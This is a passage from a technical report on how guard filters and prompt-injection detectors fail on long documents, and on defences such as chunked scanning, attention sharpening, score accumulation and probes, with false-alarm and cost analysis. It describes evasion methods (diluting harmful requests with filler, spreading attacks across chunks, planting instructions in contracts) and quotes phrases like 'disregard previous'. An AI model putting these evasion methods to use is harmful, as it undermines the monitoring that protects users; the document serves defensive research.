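|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
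| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard has a wide enough window that it hardly needs chunked scanning. The 40-page contract is 12,000 to 20,000 words long, and the filter's recall at about that length was only 5 points lower than on a short message. It also flagged about a fifth of the harmless texts at every length, although some of the benchmarks deliberately include harmless requests that look suspicious.

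LlamaGuard3 had already lost almost half of its recall by 1,000 words. Over the full range of lengths, the share of harmless texts it passed rose from 92 to 98 per cent. An operator who judged it by users' complaints would think it worked better on long documents, even though it missed 85 per cent of the harmful ones.

Two other filters, WildGuard-7B and NemotronGuardV3-8B, failed in a way that is easier to spot. On more than a third of the longest texts, they returned answers that the researchers' program couldn't interpret as "safe" or "unsafe", which the researchers counted as errors. A gateway that forwards a request only after a "safe" result would block these texts.

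Filters also detected the passage more often at the beginning or end of a text than in the middle, and the difference was 31 points for user prompts of about 16,000 words. The sentence on page 30 of the contract is in the middle, where filters are more likely to miss it.

The main limitation is that these texts are synthetic. They place a harmful request among unrelated encyclopaedia articles, whereas in a real document the surrounding text may be about the same subject. Chen and colleagues tested part of this by choosing Wikipedia passages similar in topic to the harmful request, which raised recall by 2 to 4 points at most lengths. They also tried other filler. Recall across six filters still fell by 41 points with real chat conversations, 35 with program code and 33 with Chinese text, so the decline doesn't depend on English Wikipedia.

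An experiment with general-purpose models found the same tendency at shorter lengths. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters a numbered list of sentences and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. As the researchers added harmless sentences around a fixed number of harmful ones, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. The models found explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse.

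### Dilution

A longer text has more tokens, and the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of them. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts, again ranging from 256 to 32,768 words, and filled each one with copies of the harmful passage so that the harmful share stayed at 100 per cent.

Recall fell from 85 to 68 per cent on the repeated passages and from 76 to 25 per cent with harmless filler. Length alone therefore lowers recall somewhat, but most of the loss appears only when harmless text dilutes the harmful passage. The comparison is imperfect because a filter that misses one copy of a repeated passage can still catch another, which could hide part of the effect of length.

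Long inputs weaken these filters because of how the model divides its attention. A filter of this kind gives its verdict as the next word, and while producing that word, the model spreads its attention across all the tokens in the input. The shares add up to one, so filler takes attention away from the harmful passage. In the six filters the researchers examined, the passage's share of attention was three to five times smaller in the longest texts than in the shortest. The filters' scores for "unsafe" relative to "safe" fell along with it.

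On texts of about 8,000 to 32,000 words, the filter's average recall was 48 per cent when it could attend to the whole input. Recall rose to 70 per cent when the filter could attend only to the harmful passage. It dropped to 24 per cent when the filter could attend only to an equal amount of random filler, so shortening the text helps only if the harmful part remains.

Chunking raises the harmful share of the text being scanned wherever the harmful passage is, so the gateway doesn't need to locate it first. If the sentence planted in the contract is 25 words long, it makes up between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of the whole document, but about 20 per cent of a 128-word chunk.

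### How much recall chunks restore

Chen and colleagues tested chunks of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words, without overlap, and treated a text as harmful if the filter flagged any chunk. Their full method first runs the filter on the whole text and accepts an "unsafe" verdict at once. If the verdict is "safe", the method looks up the best chunk size for a text of that length and scans the chunks, unless the best setting for that length is not to chunk. Prompts and model answers have separate settings.

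The researchers chose these settings using one part of their synthetic texts, then tested the method on the rest and on four other collections. The table gives averages over six filters, and its last column shows the results of a second method, attention sharpening. The scores are recall for the two collections that contain only attacks and F1 for the others. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines recall with the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

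| Test collection | Whole text | With chunks | With sharpened attention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passages in Wikipedia text (F1) | 65 | 82 | 76 |
| Many-shot jailbreaks (recall) | 74 | 100 | 80 |
| Harmful requests in model-written filler (recall) | 65 | 81 | 75 |
| Padded model answers, first set (F1) | 52 | 78 | 71 |
| Padded model answers, second set (F1) | 54 | 76 | 69 |

Chunked scanning produced an average gain of about 22 points, with most of the improvement in filters that had been doing badly. NemotronGuardV3 gained 40 points and LlamaGuard3 gained 26, while Qwen3Guard gained less than 2 and PolyGuard gained nothing. An operator should therefore test the filter on long texts before adding chunked scanning.

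About 3 of the 22 points come from one filter, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, on many-shot jailbreaks. Its recall on them was only 11 per cent, because the invented exchanges in the prompt disrupted its output and left 88 per cent of its answers unreadable. Chunking raised its recall to 100 per cent, which is a real benefit but has little to do with dilution.

The elaborate choice of settings adds very little. Using one fixed chunk size for each filter raised the average over the five collections from 62 to 82, and the full method raised it to 84. On synthetic texts of about 1,000 to 16,000 words, 128-word chunks worked best, but the other sizes were usually within 2 points. An operator could reasonably start with 128 or 256 words and adjust from there. At 128 words, the contract would need roughly 95 to 160 chunks, many more than the chunk formula gives for a 510-token filter.

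At the greatest length, the full method processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single call. Processing the text twice, once whole and once in chunks, accounts for 2 of that 2.9. The rest is probably the filter's instructions, which the program has to resend with every chunk.

F1 also obscures the fact that smaller chunks flag more harmless texts. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) explains that the chance of a false alarm grows with every chunk scanned.

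Chunked scanning appears to work less well against planted instructions. *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of long-text tests for prompt injection, varied the chunk size for several existing injection detectors. Larger chunks made most of them miss more attacks, and smaller chunks caused many more false alarms. No detector balanced these two errors well at any size, and the researchers concluded that chunking alone is insufficient. The tests also suggest that added text weakens other defences. Attacks never succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist injected instructions, when the input was short, but they succeeded 78 per cent of the time after the researchers added harmless context.

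#### Sharpening the filter's attention

The second method leaves the text whole and changes how the filter distributes its attention. A language model has hundreds of attention heads, each weighing the tokens separately. Chen and colleagues found that a small group of heads concentrates on harmful passages at every length. The top 5 per cent of heads accounted for 28 to 52 per cent of the attention the passage received.

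An attention head gives each token a match score z, and the token's share of attention is proportional to exp(z / τ). Normally τ is 1, but the researchers set it between 0.1 and 0.7 for the selected heads only, which widens the difference between high and low scores. Suppose 1 per cent of a text's tokens are harmful, and a head gives them a score of 3 and the filler a score of 1. The harmful tokens receive about 7 per cent of the head's attention when τ is 1 and about 36 per cent when τ is 0.5.

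The average gain was 13 points, and the method used 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single call. False alarms rose less than with chunks. The method requires access to the filter's inner workings, so it suits an operator who hosts an open model. A company that calls a commercial moderation service can only split the text.

### Each chunk is judged alone

Chunked scanning prevents dilution by separating each passage from the text around it, but some requests are harmful only in context. If a user's last line asks "how much of it would I need?", whether the request is harmful depends on what "it" refers to, which may be explained forty pages earlier. Overlapping the chunks helps only when the related parts are close together. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported that harmful requests spread thinly over a long text usually passed several guard filters, even when the chunks overlapped.

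The any-chunk rule contributes to this weakness because it compares only the highest chunk score with a threshold, typically 0.5. A request with one chunk at 0.32 among fifty near zero gets the same result as a request with ten chunks at 0.32, although the second is much more suspicious.

#### Adding up weak signals

Zhou and colleagues propose a rule that takes neighbouring scores into account. It starts from a background level b, which they set by scoring 2,000 harmless long texts and taking the 99th percentile. This gave b = 0.1093. For each chunk with score s, the rule keeps only the excess over that level:

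e = max(0, s − b)

It then looks for runs of at least two neighbouring chunks that all score above b, adds up how far the scores in each run exceed b, and takes the largest total. It blocks the request if that total is 0.5 or more. The rule ignores isolated chunks with raised scores because harmless texts in the data tended to have only one, whereas attacks had several in a row.

They demonstrate the new rule on one attack that had passed the larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2. Three neighbouring chunks had scored 0.3184, 0.3218 and 0.3157, all below the threshold of 0.5. Their excesses are 0.2091, 0.2125 and 0.2064, which add up to 0.628, so the rule would have blocked the request.

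One success shows that the rule can work, but not how many such attacks it would catch or how many harmless documents it would block. The researchers call the rule an initial mitigation. They leave open whether it would withstand an attacker who knows about it, and they expect that very long harmless texts may need different settings.

The arithmetic supports that second concern, because the total grows with the length of the run. If every chunk of a document scored 0.12, each would add 0.0107, and 47 in a row would be enough to block the document. The contract, for comparison, makes 32 to 53 chunks without overlap. Few harmless chunks should score that high, but they might well in a document whose subject raises the score throughout, such as a manual on writing prompts.

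The demonstration used chunks that did not overlap. If chunks overlap by half, a single odd sentence in the shared text can raise the scores of two neighbouring chunks, so it no longer counts as isolated under the rule. An operator using the rule with overlapping chunks would have to retune b and probably require longer runs.

#### A larger test, on conversations

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, tested a related idea on the turns of a conversation. Each turn gets a score based on a list of suspicious phrases. Averaging the scores fails because it ignores persistence, so four turns at 0.5 have the same average as one. Corll's formula instead takes the highest score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns with any match. It also adds bonuses for signs such as several kinds of suspicious phrase or steadily rising scores. Four turns at 0.5 then total 0.95, above the blocking threshold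 of 0.7.

On 10,654 conversations, 588 of them attacks, the formula had a recall of 90.8 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1.2 per cent. This is much stronger evidence than a single case, but a program assembled nearly all of the attacks from a stock of suspicious sentences, which made them more uniform than real attacks would be. For example, raising the factor from 0.375 to 0.400 increased recall by 12 points because a whole group of attacks had exactly the same score and crossed the threshold together.

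Corll also tested the formula on two collections in which no single message contained a suspicious phrase. It caught none of those attacks, because adding up scores doesn't help when every score is zero. A filter that scores meaning instead of matching a list of phrases might give some of those messages a low but usable score.

The formula would also need changes before it could work on documents. Its score rises with the share of turns that match, and that share is tiny in a long document. Three suspicious chunks out of fifty would add only 0.027 to the score. Zhou and colleagues' sum avoids this dilution, but it grows with the length of the text.

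### Checks that read across chunks

#### Rescanning suspicious chunks together

Zhou and colleagues also suggest joining the chunks with raised scores and scanning them as one text, so that the filter can assess related parts together without most of the filler. The experiment in which Chen and colleagues hid everything except the harmful passage gives some reason to expect an improvement, but they knew where the passage was, and a gateway would have to estimate its location from the scores.

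The joined text has to fit within the filter's length limit. Three full chunks for Llama Prompt Guard 2 come to 1,530 tokens, three times its limit, so the second scan needs either a filter with a wider window or a way to pick out the most suspicious sentences. Three chunks would be about 1,000 words, and at that length even LlamaGuard3's recall was 38 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for PolyGuard.

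The second scan adds little compute overall because few requests need it, but it covers only the passages the first scan selected. It therefore misses related passages whose scores didn't stand out in the first scan. The gateway could always include the user's latest question in the joined text, since that question often determines what the rest of the request is for.

#### A slower check on some requests

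A more thorough option is to send suspicious requests in full to a larger classifier. The first check then only flags requests for closer review, so its threshold can be much lower than if it blocked them itself.

Anthropic has tested such an arrangement on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first check that takes little computation and covers every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A second classifier, adapted from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchanges that the first check flags. In a month-long trial that blocked no requests, about 5.5 per cent of traffic went to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent of all requests. It used about one-fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a large classifier on every exchange.

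Their classifiers judge the model's answer together with the conversation that led to it. This helps with requests whose purpose is hard to recognise in the input, because the purpose often becomes clear once the model starts to respond. In an earlier comparison, testers paid to break the defences found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against separate input and output filters, and 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, against a classifier that read both together. The final two-stage system had one in 198,000 attempts.

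These results are for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they are weaker evidence about long documents. When the team used recorded attacks to compare versions of the first check, it cut every conversation to at most 20,000 tokens, and the contract may be longer than that.

An operator without Anthropic's resources could build a simpler version, with chunked scanning as the first stage and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard as the second. If 5 per cent of requests went to the second stage, that stage would cost about a twentieth as much as running it on every request, assuming requests of equal length. Long requests would probably be overrepresented in that 5 per cent, since they have more chunks that can raise suspicion. The second stage can't catch anything in requests it doesn't receive, so the operator should also send it a random sample of the other long requests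 to estimate how much the first stage misses.

#### Probes on very long inputs

The first check in Anthropic's system is a probe, which uses the main model's internal signals. Probes have an advantage over chunked scanning for requests that depend on context. The main model processes each token after all the text before it, so the signals at that token can reflect something from forty pages earlier, which a filter reading a single chunk would miss.

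Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts far longer than those in the other studies. They added whole code repositories to short requests until the prompts neared Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In the harmful prompts, a request for help with a cyberattack appeared at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The table compares several probes with two Gemini models that received the full prompt and an instruction to classify it.

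| Check | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe with a 10-token moving window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe that takes the highest token scores, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |
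| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The first probe averages the scores of all tokens, so 20 harmful tokens among 900,000 are diluted to about 0.002 per cent of the result. Using only the highest scores avoids this dilution, but a million-token prompt has many harmless tokens that could score high by chance, and one probe that did this flagged most of the harmless prompts.

The team settled on a compromise. For each position t in the text, the probe calculates a weighted average over the ten tokens that end there, and its final score is the highest of these averages:

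score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), for j from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the probe's harm score for token j and αⱼ is the weight it has learned to give that token. The probe works like the any-chunk rule applied to very small chunks that slide along the text. Each window is small enough for a short harmful request to dominate it, but usually too large for a single stray token to do so. The team trained this probe only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much, because the internal signals for such prompts don't fit in the processors' memory.

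The long prompts contained the harmful request in one piece, so the 3 per cent figure doesn't measure how well the probe would detect harmful content spread through a text. In the closest available test, which used conversations that become harmful gradually over several turns, the same probe missed 26 per cent of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 per cent. When another model disguised harmful requests as stories, the probe missed 42 per cent. All these results concern cyberattacks, and the researchers warn that many of the error margins are wide.

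A probe also works later than a guard filter, after the main model has begun processing the text. It can stop the answer and any tool calls, but it can't keep the text from the model. An operator who hosts an open model can train a probe and use it alongside chunked scanning, while a company that uses a supplier's model has to rely on whatever probes the supplier runs.

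## What these defences cost document analysis

A length cap rejects some long documents, and chunked scanning can block a harmless one because a single chunk looks suspicious. Both problems mainly affect people who work with long texts, such as lawyers, auditors, doctors and researchers.

### Which documents a cap turns away

A typical contract is shorter than the 40-page example. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, measured the lengths of 683 contracts from a commercial contract-review service and 510 that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The median was about 6,400 tokens in both groups. But a tenth of the commercial contracts had more than 11,392 tokens, a tenth of the SEC filings had more than 24,530, and the longest contract had 182,367.

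Single medical documents are also short. The 52 hospital discharge summaries in *CliniCIRCA* (2026) average 11,871 characters, or about 3,000 tokens. A patient's whole record can be far longer. Fifty documents of that length come to about 148,000 tokens. The table's figures for annual reports and books are based on a 200-page report and a 300-page book, at the earlier rates of 400 to 670 tokens a page.

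| Document | Tokens | Cap of 10,000 | Cap of 65,536 | Cap of 200,000 |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 700–6,200 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Median contract | 6,400 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 40-page contract | 16,000–27,000 | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| Annual report | 80,000–133,000 | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
| Patient record of 50 documents | 148,000 | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
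| Longest contract | 182,367 | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
| Book | 120,000–200,000 | Refused | Refused | Borderline |

The book is borderline because the system prompt and the user's question also count towards the cap. A cap of 10,000 tokens would block more than a tenth of the commercial contracts. It would also block about a third of the SEC filings, if their lengths roughly follow a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale).

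Page counts are only a rough guide to tokens. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports about 2.4 to 5.5 bytes per token, depending on the document. At those rates, a 600,000-byte book could have anywhere from 109,000 to 250,000 tokens. The ratio also depends on language. The Greek government decisions in *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) average 5,936 characters and 5,456 tokens, or about 1.1 characters per token. With such a tokeniser and the same cap, a Greek official could submit only about a quarter as much text as someone writing in English.

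### How long requests are in practice

*Denoising Surface* (2026) reports a median prompt length of only 42 tokens in two public collections of chats that researchers use to test AI services. Requests to commercial services are now much longer. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests to one hosting platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Inputs ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, with a monthly median in the thousands, and the totals give an average of about 5,850 tokens per request. *State of AI* (2026), a study of the model marketplace OpenRouter, reports a similar average of over 6,000, up from about 1,500 in early 2024. Programming accounts for most of that growth.

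The number of requests a length cap refuses can understate how much text goes unprocessed. *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a day of traffic at Alibaba. Requests over 32,000 tokens, which a cap at that length would refuse, made up only 4 to 8 per cent of arrivals but 32 to 54 per cent of input tokens.

Many of these long requests are probably for document work. In *FineServe*, a study of 1.48 billion requests, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that smaller models gave shorter answers to very long prompts than to medium-length ones. They suggest this is partly because people often submit long texts to be summarised.

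### How false alarms accumulate

Under the any-chunk rule, a harmless document gets through only if the filter passes every chunk. If the filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless chunks, it passes one chunk with probability 1 − f and all n chunks with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that it blocks the document is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At SusFactor's settings, a document of 100,000 tokens makes 218 chunks. A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per chunk would block about 20 per cent of such documents. To keep the share of blocked documents down to a, the operator needs a rate per chunk of

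f = 1 − (1 − a)^(1/n)

For 218 chunks and a limit of 1 per cent, f is about 0.005 per cent, or one false alarm in roughly 22,000 harmless chunks. The table shows the results of both formulas for several lengths.

| Harmless document | Chunks | Blocked if f = 1% | Blocked if f = 0.1% | f needed to block only 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average discharge summary | 7 | 7% | 0.7% | 0.14% |
| Median contract | 14 | 13% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
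| 40-page contract, higher estimate | 59 | 45% | 6% | 0.017% |
| 100,000 tokens | 218 | 89% | 20% | 0.0046% |
| A million tokens | 2,174 | Nearly 100% | 89% | 0.0005% |

Suppliers often report recall at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, as Meta does for Llama Prompt Guard 2. That rate may suit short prompts, but when documents are scanned in chunks, it would block almost nine in ten harmless documents of 100,000 tokens. Heavy overlap between chunks causes the same problem in much shorter documents. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* gives the example of a 2,000-word document split into 402 chunks, which a filter with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would block 98 per cent of the time.

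The formula assumes that the filter's mistakes on different chunks are independent. But the chunks of a document share a subject, a style and often a layout, so a filter that wrongly flags one is more likely to wrongly flag another. In the extreme case, where the filter flags either every chunk of a document or none, it blocks only a share f of documents, whatever their length. The formula therefore tends to overstate the number of blocked documents. But correlation also concentrates false alarms on the same kinds of document, so some users may find that the filter blocks nearly everything they submit.

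In the contract tests, mistakes on chunks of the same document were strongly correlated. For one filter, from the company Protect AI, the choice of contract explained 97 per cent of the variation in scores, and the instruction that Heimann and colleagues had planted explained almost none. This filter flagged 61 per cent of the harmless commercial contracts, which average 14.7 chunks. If its mistakes were independent from chunk to chunk, it should have flagged about 74 per cent of the SEC filings, which average 21 chunks, but it flagged only 43 per cent.

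### False alarms on real documents

Heimann and colleagues ran eleven guard filters and two Claude models on the contracts, mostly in chunks of 512 tokens without overlap. They also planted instructions to an AI reviewer in 60 contracts from each collection. They scored detection by comparing each altered contract with its original, and random guessing would score 0.5. The table shows some of the results.

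| Filter | False alarms, commercial contracts | False alarms, SEC filings | Detection score, commercial | Detection score, SEC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | 1% | 0.2% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| PIGuard | 9% | 12% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Horizon Labs | 15% | 12% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 61% | 43% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| deepset | 91% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
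| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The smaller Meta filter raised no false alarms because it hardly flagged anything, including the attacks. For comparison, Heimann and colleagues wrote five search patterns for phrases such as "disregard previous". These flagged at most 0.3 per cent of harmless contracts and caught two of the nine planted instructions. None of the eleven filters did better on both counts. Some of the planted instructions were worded as ordinary contract clauses, which makes this test harder than most but realistic for contract review.

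*LongPIBench* found the opposite fault in Llama Prompt Guard 2, which flagged 68 per cent of harmless research papers, 49 per cent of CVs and every email thread in the benchmark's real-world data. This may be partly because this test gave detectors each document whole, whereas Meta designed the filter for 512 tokens at a time.

A low false alarm rate on one kind of text is a poor guide to the rate on another. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), the second version of Protect AI's filter flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless web pages and 1.2 per cent of emails, but 30 per cent of the harmless tool outputs in a test of AI agents. Because each task involved several outputs, the filter would have stopped 69 per cent of the tasks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a detector that flagged nearly every harmless document from outside the subject area of its training data. An operator therefore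 has to measure false alarms on documents like those its users submit.

#### Documents about attacks

Security reports, incident summaries and training manuals are especially likely to raise false alarms because they contain the language of attacks. NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in prompt injections, tests for this. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that a filter called Granite flagged 1.8 per cent of the prompts with one such word and 10.6 per cent of those with three. Another filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. A third, PIGuard, was trained to avoid this mistake, but Mozilla.ai's documentation page *PIGuard* reports a false-alarm rate of 8.4 per cent on NotInject and warns that the test data may be contaminated.

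NotInject contains prompts, and a report has many more places than a prompt to trigger a false alarm. If a security report were split into ten chunks, each with an independent 10.6 per cent chance of a false alarm, the filter would block the report about two times in three. A report that quotes an attack in full is even harder for the filter to judge correctly, because the chunk with the quotation contains exactly what the filter should detect, and the sentence explaining that it is a quotation may be in the previous chunk.

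Ordinary technical writing causes a milder form of the problem. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports false alarms on 5.7 per cent of harmless retrieved texts, mostly texts with instruction-like language, such as documentation of system commands.

### Reducing false alarms

#### A threshold for each length

The operator can require a higher score to block a longer document. The formula gives the target false alarm rate, but measuring a rate that low takes a lot of text. The 1,193 contracts make about 20,800 chunks, and a filter with a rate of 0.0046 per cent would raise only about one false alarm across all of them.

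Working with whole documents is easier. The operator can collect several hundred harmless documents in each range of lengths, record each document's highest chunk score, and set the threshold for that range at the 99th percentile of those scores. About 1 per cent of similar documents will then exceed it. Because the scores come from real documents, this method also accounts for correlation between chunks.

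How much recall a filter loses when its threshold is raised depends on how well it separates attacks from harmless text. When Heimann and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1 per cent of contracts, Horizon Labs' filter had the highest recall, at 38 per cent on the commercial contracts and about 32 per cent on the SEC filings. PIGuard's recall was 31 per cent on the SEC filings but only 5 per cent on the commercial contracts. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly even at 2,000 words, so a higher threshold would have reduced its recall only slightly.

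Thresholds that rise with document length also give attackers a reason to add filler, because a planted instruction is more likely to pass under a higher threshold.

#### A second check on flagged chunks

A stronger model can check each chunk that the first filter flags. If the first filter wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless chunks, a harmless document of 100,000 tokens produces an average of 0.2 flagged chunks, so the second model processes an average of about 110 tokens of it. If the second model clears nine in ten of these chunks, the share of such documents that the service blocks falls from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent.

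Heimann and colleagues tested this arrangement with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the first check and Claude Opus 4.8 as the second. On the commercial contracts, the second check cut false alarms from 1.7 per cent to zero while recall stayed at 90 per cent. It added about 0.02 cents per contract, and the two checks together cost less than a sixth as much as running Opus on everything. Raising Haiku's threshold instead cut false alarms only to 0.5 per cent and lowered recall to 84 per cent.

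They also planted a harmless clause asking any AI reviewer to include the agreement's effective date in its summary. Haiku alone flagged this clause 80 per cent of the time, while the two models together never did. Such clauses may well become more common in contracts as lawyers come to expect AI readers.

Overall recall is the first filter's recall multiplied by the share of caught attacks that the second model confirms. In this test, the second model confirmed all of them. But the planted instructions targeted the assistant reviewing the contract, and an attacker who knew about the second model could try to mislead it too.

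#### Removing the passage

The gateway can also delete the flagged chunk and send the rest of the document to the main model. With a false alarm, the user then loses about a page of text instead of the whole document. If the filter flags the right chunk, deleting it keeps the attack from the main model, but part of the attack may get through if the instruction extends into the next chunk. When chunks overlap, a deleted passage may also remain in a neighbouring chunk, so the gateway has to delete the passage from the original text, not just drop a chunk from a list.

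*LongPIBench* tested a more precise version called PromptLocate, which finds the planted instruction in a document that a detector has flagged and removes only that part. In synthetic documents, attacks succeeded 94 to 100 per cent of the time without a defence and 32 to 56 per cent after removal. In real-world documents, they still succeeded 23 to 87 per cent of the time after removal, depending on the task. Blocking every flagged document would have stopped more attacks, but this detector also flagged most harmless documents.

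An author can exploit removal to hide text, as with a refused file. A supplier could put an obvious attack phrase next to an unfavourable liability clause so that the gateway deletes both. The user therefore needs a way to open the original passage.

### Splitting a document for the main model

When a length cap blocks a document, users often split it themselves, ask about each part separately and combine the answers. The main model then has only one part at a time, whereas with chunked scanning it has the whole document.

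Processing a document in parts can separate facts that belong together. Suppose page 3 of a contract defines "excluded losses" and page 30 limits the supplier's liability for everything except excluded losses. An assistant reading only pages 21 to 40 can report the limit but not what it covers. Adding a summary of the earlier pages helps only if the summary includes the definition, and a model that hasn't read page 30 may omit the definition as routine. *ToM* (2025), which proposes organising the parts as a tree, describes this loss of long-range connections as the main difficulty with processing parts independently.

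*ChunkRank* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on whole documents and on documents split into pieces. For the split documents, the program kept the first answer that any piece produced. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Type of question | In pieces | Whole document |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single fact, Natural Questions | 36.0 | 35.0 |
| Single fact, TriviaQA | 59.0 | 57.0 |
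| Combining several facts, HotpotQA | 34.6 | 55.1 |

Splitting the documents made little difference to scores on simple questions but lowered them by 20 points on questions that required combining facts. The HotpotQA documents averaged only about 1,300 tokens, and the researchers cut them into pieces of 256, so the test shows how splitting causes the loss but not how large the loss would be for an annual report. The test also kept the first answer, which is cruder than merging all the answers.

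In a test on longer documents, splitting them made almost no difference to the score. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 images of documents of 100 pages or more and asked 817 questions about them. Sending all the pages in one request scored 0.204 out of 1, and splitting the pages and merging the answers scored 0.193. Both scores were far below the 0.444 that the single-request method achieved on shorter documents. That method was at a disadvantage because the service shrinks page images when a request contains more than 100. Splitting avoided the shrinking but didn't raise the score, which the researchers attribute partly to lost context between the parts.

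The recommended alternative is to select a few relevant pages for each question. This works under a fairly small length limit when the question is specific. A lawyer looking for a contract's notice period loses little, but one checking whether any two clauses contradict each other needs the whole contract.

### Who pays, and when it is worth it

Users lose time when a document fails because of the cap or threshold the operator chose. People outside the service can also be worse off. Heimann and colleagues warn that parties whose contracts are longer or more heavily formatted may get worse service for reasons unrelated to risk. They recommend alerting a lawyer instead of blocking the review, although lawyers who receive many false alerts may start to ignore the alerts.

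Blocking flagged documents is worth the cost if

q × r × H > (1 − q) × b × C

where q is the share of documents that contain an attack, r is the filter's recall, H is the loss from a successful attack, b is the share of harmless documents that the filter blocks and C is the cost of dealing with each of those.

Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an attack, the filter catches 90 per cent of attacks, and each wrongly blocked document costs $20 of a lawyer's time. If the filter blocks 20 per cent of harmless documents, it pays for itself only if a successful attack would cost more than about $44,000. If a second check reduces the blocked share to 2.2 per cent without missing more attacks, that threshold falls to about $4,900. A company reviewing contracts worth millions could justify either version. An app that summarises novels probably has too little at stake for either, so its developer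 might do better to limit what the assistant can do after reading an unscanned text.

The hardest figure to estimate is q. Heimann and colleagues note that there are few documented cases of prompt injection in contract review, but *LongPIBench* cites news reports of researchers who hid instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI systems. A journal therefore has a stronger reason to accept false alarms than its number of submissions would suggest, especially as an editor can read a flagged passage in a minute or two.

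In a hospital, both kinds of mistake can harm a patient. A planted instruction could make the AI omit an allergy from a summary, and a wrongly blocked record could hide it from a doctor who needs to know within minutes. C may then be as large as H, and a strict threshold can do more harm than good. It would be safer to show the original record at once, mark the flagged passage and withhold only the AI summary until someone has checked it.

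Even where the overall rate of refusals and false alarms is acceptable, the rate for a few groups may be much higher. For example, a service that blocks 1 per cent of all harmless documents may be blocking most of those from a single security firm. The operator can check for this by breaking down refusals and false alarms by language, document type and customer.

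## What these defences cost work with code repositories

A coding agent's requests usually grow long gradually, as it opens dozens of files, runs commands and reads their output, all of which stays in the conversation. The main model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's program resends the whole conversation each time. A gateway that scans every request in full will scan the first file again on every later turn.

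### Repeated and incremental scanning

Suppose a session has 40 turns, each of them one call to the main model, and each turn adds 5,000 tokens. The first request holds 5,000 tokens, the second 10,000 and the last 200,000. If n is the number of turns and a the number of new tokens per turn, a gateway that rescans everything processes

a × n × (n + 1) / 2

tokens, which comes to 4.1 million. With incremental scanning, the gateway sends the filter only the new text, or 200,000 tokens in all. The table compares the two methods. The times are for Meta's smaller filter with 510-token chunks and a 50-token overlap, and the charge is for Azure Prompt Shields at four characters a token.

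| | Rescanning everything | Scanning only new text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tokens scanned | 4,100,000 | 200,000 |
| Chunks | 8,928 | 440 |
| Total scanning time, one worker | 2 min 52 s | 8.5 s |
| Wait before turn 40 | 8.4 s | 0.2 s |
| Azure charge | $6.23 | $0.30 |

As a session gets longer, rescanning takes more work relative to incremental scanning, rising from about 20 times as much at 40 turns to about 40 times as much at 80 turns.

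Forty turns is not an extreme case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study the company commissioned in which some coding sessions had already produced 50 or more permission requests, which suggests dozens of turns. Developers also run several sessions at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer at Nuro who usually has three or four open.

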